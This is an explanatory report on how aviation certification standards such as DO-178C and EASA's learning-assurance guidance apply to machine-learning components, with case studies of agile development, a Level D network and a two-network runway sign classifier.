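# Agile validation of AI in safety-critical aviation systems

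## How aircraft systems are certified and why machine learning does not fit easily

Certification is the process by which an aviation authority determines that an aircraft, and every system that affects its safety, is fit to enter service. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Neither dictates in detail how a manufacturer must work. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that industry bodies such as SAE International, RTCA and EUROCAE usually write technical standards, which have no legal force, and the authority then agrees with each applicant which of them will count as a way to comply. These methods were developed for systems that engineers specify, build, test and then leave alone until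 there is a reason to change them. With machine learning, engineers instead give a program examples, adjust it until its answers fit, and repeat the process when better examples arrive.

ACAS X, a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems, shows the difficulty. ACAS Xa replaces TCAS II, which now tells airline pilots to climb or descend away from another aircraft, while ACAS Xu serves uncrewed aircraft and can also advise turns. The designers compute the best advisory for each encounter in advance and store the results in tables, which in raw form need hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the 512 megabytes of memory in a current flight-management computer. Researchers therefore train neural networks (functions with many adjustable numbers) to reproduce the tables in far less space.

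The other system is a runway detector, which determines whether a camera image from an approaching aircraft contains a runway. Durand and colleagues treat it as a small part of a vision-based landing system, in which conventional software limits and monitors its output. Anyone can check the ACAS X network's answers against the table of right answers, but no such table exists for photographs of runways.

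### Verification, validation and the five levels

Aviation engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements and the product are right for the intended use. Suppose a runway detector is required to find the runway from three miles out. Tests at three miles verify the detector. If the landing system needs the runway found at five miles, the detector has passed its tests but the requirement is wrong. Validation is the process meant to find that error.

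In machine learning, a "validation set" is data used to tune a model during development. A good score on it does not count as validation in the aviation sense.

How much checking a system needs depends on what happens when it fails. Applicants list each function of the aircraft, work out how it could fail and how bad the result would be, and use that severity to assign a development assurance level from A to E. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a permitted failure rate for each severity. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) matches the severities to the levels and provides the examples for levels B and E. The examples for A and C come from an illustrative hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues, and the example for D follows the FAA's illustration of a minor failure.

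| Level | Severity of failure | Permitted average rate per flight hour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | Supplying the aircraft's pitch angle |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ or less | ACAS X |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | Camera-based runway detector |
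| D | Minor: slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | A function whose failure means a routine change of flight plan |
| E | No safety effect | none set | Film recommendations for passengers |

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours rests on rough estimates that date back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which left one per ten million hours for all system failures. It then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways of failing catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them. The FAA has kept the resulting limit because the safety record in service has been acceptable. It also warns that meeting the limit is not enough, and it forbids any design in which a single failure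 can be catastrophic, however improbable. It requires no calculation for minor failures.

Durand and colleagues count failures per approach instead of per flight hour, and they allow the detector to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. That is roughly ten times the FAA's figure for a major failure. The value is only notional, but anyone who uses it in a real project should notice the difference.

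These rates apply to failures, such as a sensor breaking, but not to mistakes in requirements or design, which matter more for machine learning. The FAA calls such mistakes *errors* and treats them as possible causes of failures, not as failures themselves. Engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing everything, but a complex system has too many states to list or needs too many tests to run. Applicants therefore use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. A level A rating on a piece of software indicates how carefully people developed it, not that anyone has measured its failure rate at one in a billion hours.

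### The V-model and its standards

Early software projects followed a "waterfall" process, in which each phase had to finish before the next could start. The V-model, which became the norm for safety-critical aviation, keeps the order of phases but pairs each design step with a test step. On the left side of the V, engineers work down from the needs of the whole aircraft to requirements for systems, and then to requirements for individual software and hardware components. On the right side, they work back up, testing the components, then the systems, then the aircraft, each against the requirements written at the same level.

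SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the upper part of the V, which is validating requirements and verifying the design for the aircraft and its systems. DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. None of the three standards is compulsory. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which dates from the previous edition, ARP4754A, describes the guidelines as one acceptable method. An applicant who uses them must propose assurance levels in a certification plan and get the FAA to agree.

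DO-178C matters most for learned components, because a trained network runs on the aircraft as software. Engineers who follow the standard must link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. The links run in both directions, so an inspector can start from any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it.

The developers must also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Level B software needs decision coverage, which means every decision in the code must come out both true and false at some point during testing. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), as *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) explains. For example, if the code warns the crew when the aircraft is low *and* the landing gear is up, the tests must show that each of those conditions can change the outcome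 on its own. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there.

### How engineers build a model and freeze it

Most proposals for learned components in aircraft rely on supervised learning. Engineers collect inputs, such as images from the approach to an airport, and label each with the right output. A training program runs the model on the inputs, measures the difference between its outputs and the labels, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that difference. It repeats this many times, so the model can learn to identify a runway without anyone writing a rule that defines one.

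Engineers split the data into training, validation and test sets before they start. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. Developers have no access to the test set, because a model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate quality or certification team keep the test set.

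The first model is rarely good enough, so developers look at its mistakes, collect more examples of the kind it gets wrong, correct faulty labels, remove images from a camera that the aircraft no longer carries, and train again. To reproduce a model later, they have to record the exact data, the model's structure and settings, its starting parameters, the seeds of the random-number generators, and the versions of the hardware and software used for training. Durand and colleagues suggest handling changes to the data as formal engineering change orders, as a manufacturer would handle a change to a part.

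Developers eventually release a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed in operation. Durand and colleagues exclude models that keep learning in flight, because these would soon differ from the version that was verified. EASA takes the same position in its proposed rules, and its statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* refers to "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". Freezing gives inspectors a fixed system to examine, as they have always had, but it does not help them verify the next version.

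### Where the fit breaks down

The first difficulty is tracing requirements to code. An engineer derives each number in a yaw controller from physics or a requirement and can explain it. A neural network may contain millions of parameters set by training. Different groups of them matter for different inputs, and no one can say which requirement a particular parameter serves. Durand and colleagues conclude that tracing a parameter to a requirement would mean tracing the training data to it, so the data needs the scrutiny that inspectors now give to code. EASA also holds that existing development assurance does not suit learning processes, and it has extended the V-model into what it calls a W-shaped process. For now it will not accept learned items at level A or B, which excludes a neural ACAS X at level B but not a runway detector at level C.

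A frozen network of the kind in question here gives the same output every time for the same input, and Durand and colleagues deal only with such models. Engineers can repeat a test on one as often as they like, but they lack a reason to trust its answer on an image they never tried. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore wrong, for these networks, to claim that a network's output is "non-deterministic by design" and so defeats the usual practice of repeating a test to confirm its result. The paper also quotes a better description of the problem from a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, in which the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic".

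Code coverage is not much help either, because it was designed for programs whose behaviour depends on their branches, while a network's behaviour depends on its parameters. The code that runs a typical feed-forward network is short. It multiplies the inputs by stored parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this layer by layer. Nearly every input runs all of it. Often the only decision in the code is whether a value is negative, and a single image produces both outcomes thousands of times. A handful of tests can therefore reach 100% coverage, and they would still reach it if someone replaced the trained parameters with random numbers.

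Retraining is probably the worst problem for a certification process that approves fixed designs. An engineer who edits one routine in conventional software can often show that the rest of the program does not depend on it. But retraining a neural network can change parameters throughout it, and each output depends on many of them. If developers add a thousand pictures of snow-covered runways to the training data to fix one weakness, they have to test whether the new model is now wrong about other cases the old one got right, such as a dry runway at noon.

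Under FAA guidance, any modification requires at least an assessment of its effect on the existing safety analysis. Sometimes the outcome is a simple statement that the analysis still applies, but that statement seems hard to justify for a retrained network without new evidence. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, notes that retraining on new operational data can improve a model but also reopens the question of certification. Christensen and colleagues expect every new version of ACAS X to go through extensive certification work.

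### Development in short cycles

Software teams outside aviation gave up on the waterfall model, which runs a project as one long series of stages, because it led to slow delivery and poor communication between teams. Agile development, named after a 2001 manifesto, uses short rounds of work and frequent feedback instead. Under continuous integration, developers merge each change into the shared code as soon as they can, and automated tests run on the result. DevOps brings developers together with the people who operate the product. They plan, code, build, test, release, deploy, operate and monitor, then use what they learn from monitoring in the next plan. This suits machine learning, where developers routinely retrain models.

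DevOps suits aviation much less well than it suits web services. Christensen and colleagues point out that DevOps teams keep documentation to the minimum they need, while aviation engineers document every stage exhaustively. Releasing a web service may only involve copying files from one computer to another, but releasing aircraft software almost always involves certification. An airline could perhaps update its film recommendations overnight, since level E software needs no certification, but nobody proposes updating collision avoidance that way.

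Agile validation is an attempt to bring short development cycles to systems that need certification. Engineers would repeat the checks, mostly automatically, each time the model changes, so that every version has its own evidence. They may not be able to produce this evidence as fast as they can retrain the model and still keep it as rigorous as aviation certification requires today.

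## What existing software rules already allow

DO-178C sets objectives and the records needed to prove each one, and lets developers choose the order of the work. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) lists 26 objectives at Level D, 62 at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A. The FAA's order on software approval also permits non-sequential life cycles if the applicant demonstrates every objective. A team may therefore specify, code and test one function before starting the next, even at Level A.

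Most aerospace companies chose the waterfall or the V-model anyway, partly because audits fit them well. The authority normally reviews a project four times: after planning, when about half the development records exist, when about half the test records exist, and at the end. A company that finishes each phase before starting the next knows when each audit will happen. But feedback is slow. The company in Umer's study used to spend up to six months on requirements and then freeze them, and pilots often gave their first serious criticism during flight testing. New software reached production about once every two years, by which time some of the features were no longer useful.

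### What every iteration has to keep

The company in the study switched to Scrum, the most widely used agile method, in which a team works in fixed periods called sprints. Programmers in an ordinary Scrum team often code straight from a "user story", a sentence describing what a user wants. Under DO-178C, the story can count as a high-level requirement, but developers still have to break it down into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and keep the links between requirements, code and tests current. If they leave this traceability for the end, they are running a waterfall project and doing its documentation at the wrong stage.

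The team must also maintain configuration control, which means identifying every version of every item, putting each change through formal approval, and being able to rebuild any state of the software that an authority has certified. Many of the reviews and tests must also be independent, meaning someone other than the author does them. In *Adopting a DevOps strategy to develop safety-critical embedded software in avionic systems*, Louis and Baron (2024) propose putting specifications and tests through the same merge requests that programmers use for code, so that nothing enters the shared version until a second person approves it.

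Writing problem reports is probably the hardest habit for an agile team to acquire. Besides fixing a problem, developers have to record what went wrong and how they resolved it, whether the software behaved incorrectly, the team departed from its plans or a record was defective.

At Level A, developers must show MC/DC coverage on the final, integrated program, so coverage they measured in one sprint may no longer count if a later sprint changes the code.

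### One sprint on a flight-control computer

Umer followed an unnamed company as it added autopilot modes to a Level A flight-control computer. Twenty-eight people worked in sub-teams for development, simulation, testing, configuration management, documentation, quality assurance and certification. They chose four-week sprints because two weeks would have been too short to finish both the code and the compliance work. The authority accepted the plan but raised its involvement from medium to high. It made all four reviews on-site, although three had previously been desk reviews, and agreed to hold the middle two after about half of the sprints.

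An early sprint covered altitude hold. In tests with turbulence the aircraft pitched up and down too much, and the team narrowed the tolerance band from 100 feet either side of the target altitude to 50 feet within the same sprint. Under the project's rules, a change like that involves the following work:

1. Testers describe the oscillation in a problem report.
2. The configuration-management team traces which requirements, code, tests and documents the new limit affects, and puts the change through formal approval.
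3. The product owners rewrite the high-level requirement. Scrum normally has one product owner, but this project had a company system engineer, an aircraft-level system engineer and a pilot.
4. Developers revise the low-level requirements, the design and the code. Each revision gets a review, for which quality assurance is accountable.
5. Independent testers put the 50-foot limit into the expected results. They repeat the static analysis and the unit, integration and system tests, including tests of functions that should not have changed, and measure MC/DC again.
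6. Documentation staff update the trace matrix, which runs from the high-level requirement to the object code and the tests. Configuration staff store the new baseline, and quality assurance audits the work.
7. The product owners accept the behaviour and the certification team separately accepts the evidence. The team archives both decisions and closes the problem report.

The team responded to the oscillation by changing the requirement, so this was validation in the aviation sense. The old process would have handled that change poorly, because the company discouraged changes to frozen requirements and usually deferred them to a later release.

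### How much the sprints saved

Umer compares the autopilot project with a ground-collision avoidance feature, also Level A, that the same company built for the same aircraft using its waterfall process.

| Measure | Autopilot modes (Scrum) | Ground-collision avoidance (waterfall) |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | 28 | 25 |
| Duration | 7 months | nearly 9 months |
| Functional high-level requirements | 74 | 22 |
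| Effort per requirement | 17 hours | 72 hours |
| Requirement changes accepted | 5 | 0 |
| Defects per requirement | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Defects found after release | 0 | 2 |
| Average time to detect a defect | 6 days | 24 days |
| Average time to resolve a defect | 4 days | 18 days |
| Share of effort spent on rework | 13% | 22% |

The reported 76% cut in effort per requirement does not hold up well. Multiplying the hours per requirement by the number of requirements gives a total of about 1,260 hours for the Scrum project and 1,580 for the waterfall project. Both work out to roughly 180 hours a month, which is one person's working month and far less than 25 or 28 people would work. The figures look like elapsed working time divided by the number of requirements. If so, the real saving is about 20%, in line with the projects' lengths of seven and nine months, and the rest comes from splitting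 the requirements into smaller pieces. Umer concedes that the finer requirements may explain part of the gain. They also distort the defect rate. The Scrum team found about 18 defects in total and the waterfall team about 12.

Detection time, resolution time and rework are better evidence because they do not depend on how anyone counts requirements, but they still come from one pair of projects with different functions. The more solid finding is that a team completed the Level A evidence in monthly pieces and an authority was willing to review it that way. *Scrum4DO178C* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2025) reports a second Level A case. Umer's account of it is confusing because it says in one place that the method reduced verification overhead and in another that it increased it.

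In a survey after the project, 70% of the autopilot team said sprints duplicated verification work, such as running MC/DC analysis and regression tests every month. A few also noted that putting an increment into service would require flight tests, which cost too much to repeat each sprint. The company therefore produced evidence every month but left final approval until the finished release.

### Automating the evidence

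Short development cycles quickly become laborious if engineers must repeat every check after a one-line change. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues, 2020), from the Technical University of Munich, addresses this problem. In model-based development, engineers draw the design as an executable diagram and a program generates the source code from it. The Munich tool, *mrails*, keeps a graph of which reports and test results depend on which requirements and models. When somebody edits a model, the tool finds the outdated evidence and regenerates only that. Each submitted change also triggers automated tests, and the server blocks the merge if they fail.

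The group's engineers also reused the tests they wrote for the diagram, running them on the generated code and on the target hardware, so they did not have to link the tests to their requirements again.

The engineers tried the Munich process on a small system that disconnects the autopilot within 100 milliseconds of a pilot pressing a button. They estimated their output at about 30 lines of code per person per day, against an industry norm of 15 for Level C, and concluded that effort fell by half. But the norm includes all the work of certification, while the Munich process covers only a chosen subset of the objectives. It left out formal certification and some of the slow manual reviews, including the check that trace links are correct as well as present. Nobody knows how much of the reduction would remain if a team added those steps back. Two of the engineers, Myschik and Holzapfel, also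 co-wrote *A Systematic and Agile Approach* (Panchal, Hein and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later, similar process.

Most companies keep requirements, tasks and code in separate programs, which makes it hard to see what a change affects. *CertiA360* (Macedo, Fernandes and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a prototype tool of the same name that brings all three into one database. When a user enters a change request, the tool maps the items that have to change. It can also record a baseline across all the programs and display the trace links as a graph. The developers worked with aerospace specialists, whose feedback suggested that the tool "may reduce manual effort". The paper does not report how many specialists took part, and the developers did not measure the time saved or the number of affected items that the map missed. The number of missed items matters more, because nobody will retest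 an item that is not on the map. Case studies on real projects were still under way.

*Automating DO-178C Verification & Security Compliance in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (Bhagwat, Changappa and Nath, 2026) describes a pipeline closer to ordinary DevOps, which runs a set of checks whenever a programmer submits code. It compiles the program, looks for security problems and breaches of the coding standard, measures complexity, and uses a checksum on the target hardware to detect a corrupted or wrong file. It then produces a report and alerts the people responsible. It makes sense to automate these checks, but most of them concern the form of the code, and they cannot reveal that the altitude band should have been 50 feet.

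### Tool qualification and language models

Before engineers can rely on any of these tools without fully checking the output, they must qualify it, which means showing that its output can be trusted, under a companion standard called DO-330. DO-178C distinguishes tools that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators, from tools that could fail to detect one, such as test frameworks, but both kinds may need qualification. CertiA360 is not qualified, so engineers would still have to check its maps by hand. The company in Umer's study used a qualified commercial suite for static analysis, coverage and traceability, which made monthly MC/DC analysis manageable.

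The rule also limits how teams can use language models. A model can draft low-level requirements from a high-level one, write test cases, or suggest which test belongs to which requirement. It needs no qualification if an engineer then reviews its output as carefully as a colleague's work, because the engineer is not relying on the tool. The team saves writing time but still has to do the full review.

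Teams would save far more if they could skip the review, but then they would have to qualify the model. Qualification applies to one version of a tool in one use, and requires showing that the tool meets its own requirements. This is difficult for a model whose vendor updates it often and whose answers may change with the wording of the prompt. Even writing the requirements is difficult for a task such as suggesting the right trace links.

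A qualified tool can check some of a model's work, such as whether a generated test reaches the code it was meant to reach. It cannot confirm that the test's expected result matches the requirement, so for now a person has to compare them. A model that misinterprets a requirement may make the same mistake in both the code and its test.

### A neural network at Level D

The projects above dealt with conventional code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) concludes that a neural network could satisfy the existing version of the same standard at Level D.

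The argument depends on where the network sits in the chain of documents. Engineers first write ordinary requirements, in words, for what the component must do. They then train the network before the software process begins and give it to the programmers as a finished low-level requirement. A trained network describes arithmetic precisely, so programmers can write code directly from it, much as they do from the diagrams in model-based development.

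Testers then check the program against the written requirements, under normal and abnormal conditions, as they would with any other software. Nobody can trace the network's parameters to those requirements or judge the parameters by reading them, but Level D does not require either. The objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage start at Level C.

The argument applies only to frozen models, and it assumes that the conventional software around the network meets DO-178C in the usual way. Dmitriev and colleagues do not put the network's parameters in a separate data file. DO-178C lets developers keep settings in such a file and replace it without changing the program, which would be convenient for a team that retrains often. But the developers would have to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large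 network.

This reading of the rules seems right, but it mostly shows how little Level D requires. The only reason given to trust the network is that it passed its tests.

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, built on the argument and automated some of the checking. Their example, Air Sight, identifies military and civilian vehicles in images from surveillance aircraft. Software checks the dataset, the model's accuracy, its resistance to blur and noise, and whether the data have drifted from the model's training data. People review other matters, such as usability. The researchers score each activity out of 100 and weight the scores to get a total. Verification and validation scored 90.0, development 78.2, configuration management 61.5 and quality assurance 52.5. The total was 74.7, which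 they label "moderate assurance", and they conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for Level D.

DO-178C requires an applicant to meet every objective that applies, so good test results cannot make up for poor change control. Air Sight had no structured procedure for updating the model after approval, which an agile team would need. Quality assurance scored below 60, which is "insufficient" on the researchers' own scale. The researchers report no involvement by a certification authority.

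They also added random noise to the test images, and the model missed about a quarter of the objects it should have found (75% recall). They judged this acceptable because the model's predictions had drifted by less than 30%, the same limit they use to decide whether a changed dataset requires recertification. They do not derive that limit from any safety requirement. The automated checks would be worth repeating after each round of training, but the total score adds little to them.

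### Two networks at Level C

A later project by some of the Munich researchers extended the argument to the next level up. The system in *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) reads airport signs through a camera on a taxiing aircraft. If it only informs the pilot, Level D is enough. If it triggers a warning or automatic braking when the aircraft crosses a holding line without permission, it needs Level C. If it helps steer an aircraft that taxis itself, it needs Level B or A.

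For the Level C version, the team ran two networks side by side: YOLOv2, a fast detector, and Faster R-CNN, a slower two-stage design. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on images from two different flight simulators. A conventional program, the safety monitor, passes on the first network's output only if both networks identify the same sign in roughly the same part of the image. The monitor divides the area where the two bounding boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and blocks the output if the result is below 0.32. Under accepted practice for redundant designs, each network then needs to meet only Level D for the whole system to count as Level C.

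The team also found a partial substitute for traceability. They wrote requirements for the data, covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and distances from 10 to 16 metres, and tagged images with the conditions they show. A tool counts the images for each requirement, so a reviewer can see which conditions have few images, such as snow, with 48 images in a set of 552.

Level C added 23 objectives to the analysis. Dmitriev and colleagues count 14 as met directly and four as covered by tests on the network model instead of the final program, which they did not load onto aircraft hardware. They attribute the other five to the two-network design, but their table supports this for only four, including the objectives on tracing low-level requirements and on statement coverage. The table lists the fifth, on how parts of the code exchange data and control, as one that ordinary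 methods could cover but the team left out.

The design depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake, but the study does not measure how often they do. The team set the 0.32 threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and availability does not measure how well the monitor catches errors. Both networks learned from simulated images, so a feature of real fog or worn paint that neither simulator reproduces could mislead both. If their wrong answers matched, the monitor would not detect the error.

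### Why the argument stops short of levels A and B

Dmitriev and colleagues left the self-taxiing version for future work, and adding a second network will not be enough to achieve it. SAE's guidelines for aircraft systems allow two independent parts to be assigned one level below the function they share. A Level C function can therefore use two Level D networks, and Level D does not require anyone to examine a network's internals. A Level B function would need two Level C networks, each of which would have to meet the traceability and coverage objectives. The Level C classifier avoided that obstacle only because its networks did not have to meet those objectives individually. A Level A function would need two Level B networks.

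The higher levels also require more independent verification and stricter structural coverage, but the stricter coverage gives little protection here. An applicant would need direct evidence about the training data and about how the network behaves between tested cases. EASA calls the work of producing this evidence learning assurance.

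## What regulators ask of a learned component

Learning assurance extends development assurance to components that engineers train rather than program. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must also meet its requirements, generalise (work on inputs absent from its training data) and stay robust in poor conditions. The details are in Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper.

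The guidance applies to an AI/ML constituent, which includes more than the model. For the runway detector, it would include the trained network, the code that crops and rescales the camera image, and the code that turns the network's output into a runway position. The rest of the landing system goes through the ordinary V-model at the same time.

### The W-shaped process

EASA's process has two Vs side by side because engineers have to verify the model twice. They check the trained model on the computers where they developed it, then convert it into a program for the aircraft and check it again.

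| Step | Input | Output | One of EASA's objectives in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | System requirements, ConOps and OD | Requirements for the constituent and its data, and its ODD | List the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the OD |
| Data management | Those requirements and the raw data | Training, validation and test sets | Keep the three sets as independent as the requirements demand |
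| Learning management | Requirements and datasets | A recorded choice of model, training method and acceptable scores | Put a number on how much worse the model could do on new data |
| Training | Training and validation sets, chosen settings | A trained model | Show that the training process is reproducible |
| Verification of learning | Trained model and test set | Measured performance and a final description of the model | Show that small input disturbances do not upset the model anywhere in the ODD |
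| Implementation | The model description | A program or circuit that runs on the aircraft | Identify every change to the model after training and check its effect |
| Verification on the target | That program, the test set and the aircraft's computer | A tested model inside its constituent | Repeat the test-set evaluation and explain any difference |
| Check of the evidence | Records of all the steps above | Confirmation that the verification is complete | Confirm that the ODD and the datasets were appropriate |
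| Final check of requirements | The constituent installed in the whole system | A verified constituent | Verify every requirement from the first step |

The first and last steps use ordinary development assurance. Most of the validation, in the aviation sense, happens in the first step, when experts on the aircraft system and on the model check whether the requirements are correct and complete. The ODD they review may be narrower than the OD. For example, a landing system might have to work in heavier rain than its detector can handle, and the designers would then need another way to cover those conditions.

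### Data and training

EASA wants each dataset to be complete, with examples from the whole ODD, and representative, with those examples in the right proportions. To check completeness, a team can divide the ODD into boxes, such as "dusk, light rain, two to three miles out", and count the images in each. To check representativeness, it can use standard statistical tests to compare the altitudes or times of day in the dataset with those it expects in service. Both methods are of limited use for checking the content of the images, because EASA notes that nobody can codify every possible background.

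In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data point with the training and validation sets. Video frames taken a fraction of a second apart are separate data points but look almost the same, so a team could follow this rule and still gain little. Splitting the data by flight or by airport would be safer.

EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data added where real examples are hard to get, such as at the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate an existing high-fidelity model and may be tested entirely on data from that model. A network that reproduces the ACAS X tables seems to qualify.

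Before formal training starts, the applicant records the model type, the training algorithm, the starting parameters and the scores that will count as acceptable. If the safety evidence relies on the training software, the applicant must qualify that software.

Training is the least restricted step. The team can change the settings, or even the type of model, as often as it likes until the model performs well enough on the validation set. EASA asks for a record of the result, including the curves that show how the error fell during training.

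The team next evaluates the model on the test set and reports the score to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. It also has to find out how sensitive the training process is, for instance by replacing some of the training data or changing the random starting parameters and comparing the new model with the original. It then tests the model with sensor noise, snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make it fail.

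### From the trained model to the aircraft

The team now freezes the model, removes the parts used only for training, and converts it to a format that the aircraft's computer can run. Engineers often also want to shrink the network by removing connections or storing its parameters less precisely. If shrinking the network affects the model's behaviour, EASA treats it as part of the learning process, and the smaller model has to pass the verification of learning.

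Existing software and hardware standards cover most of the remaining work. But EASA says graphics processors, which run neural networks quickly, need new guidance, partly because the timing of their internal operations can vary.

The team repeats the test-set evaluation on the target hardware because, for example, a different mathematical library may round numbers differently and change some answers. It also tests the constituent against its requirements, first on the aircraft's computer and then connected to its sensors and neighbouring systems.

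EASA calls the check of the evidence "verification of verification". The team has to reconsider whether it defined the right ODD, which gives it a second chance to find a validation error. It must also have measured performance for every pair of ODD parameters, such as weather and time of day. Ten parameters with four values each give 720 pairs of values, which is feasible to cover, but more than a million full combinations, which is not. Because only pairs must be covered, a detector that fails only when snow, dusk and a short runway coincide could pass.

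### AI levels and assurance levels

EASA also sorts applications into AI levels, according to how much authority the system has:

- **AI Level 1:** a person makes every decision and carries out every action. The system either helps the person understand the situation (1A) or helps with choosing what to do (1B).
- **AI Level 2:** the system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. EASA distinguishes cooperation (2A) from collaboration (2B), in which the person and the system work as a team towards a shared goal.
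- **AI Level 3:** the system has full authority. A person may monitor it remotely (3A) or play no part (3B).

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for systems that process information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision.

Development assurance levels, unlike AI Levels, measure how much harm a failure could do. A neural ACAS Xa that tells a pilot to climb would probably be at AI Level 1B, because the pilot decides and flies the manoeuvre, yet its assurance level is B. A program that dims the cabin lights without anyone's approval would be at AI Level 3B and assurance level E. EASA uses both scales to decide which objectives apply to a project.

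The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical functions. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, which, taken literally, would exclude AI Level 2 from such functions. Autopilots already act on their own under a pilot's supervision, so authority alone seems a weak reason to reject a system. The association's stronger objection is that nobody can follow how a "black box" reaches its output, which makes failures hard to investigate.

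Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at AI Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

For now, EASA excludes learned items at assurance Levels A and B and restricts unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, to Level D. It also forbids applicants to lower the assurance level of individual items inside a constituent.

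That last rule could affect the runway sign classifier from Munich, whose designers used two Level D networks to build a Level C system. If EASA treated both networks as parts of one constituent, each would have to meet Level C and the design would lose its main advantage. To avoid this, the designers would have to argue that the networks are separate constituents.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

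EASA published Issue 02 of the Concept Paper in March 2024. It is guidance with no legal force, but EASA can apply it to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document used to settle questions specific to that project.

EASA is developing binding requirements through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into general requirements and adaptations for particular fields. EASA published the general part as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and covers supervised and unsupervised learning at AI Levels 1 and 2.

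Public comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will connect the general requirements to existing regulations, including the one on initial airworthiness, under which manufacturers get their designs approved. EASA planned to publish this proposal in 2026, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (Avionics and Testing Innovations).

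EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The proposed issue adds AI Level 3 and two more techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes a further proposal called "net safety benefit". If an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, except where a failure could be catastrophic. An EASA board would decide each case. This would be a considerable change, because certification has traditionally given no credit for accidents that a system prevents.

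The FAA has gone less far than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, Version I, released in July 2024, explains how the agency plans to develop assurance methods but does not set out objectives as EASA has. The Air Current describes the roadmap as a 31-page "living document" with seven guiding principles, which treats AI as a tool and favours introducing it in small steps. A later American research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluates verification and validation methods from work done between 2021 and 2024.

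### The unfinished industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard to establish industrial best practices for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

The standard, ED-324, is not out yet. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026, but was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

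The standard's machine-learning life cycle broadly resembles the W-shape. Engineers take requirements from ordinary system development, build the constituent under special rules for data and learning, and use existing standards for the conventional software and hardware. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, shows several differences in scope.

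| | EASA's Issue 02 | ARP6983 / ED-324, draft 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning methods | Supervised, and unsupervised at Level D | Supervised only |
| Learning in operation | Excluded | Excluded |
| Highest assurance level on aircraft | C | C |
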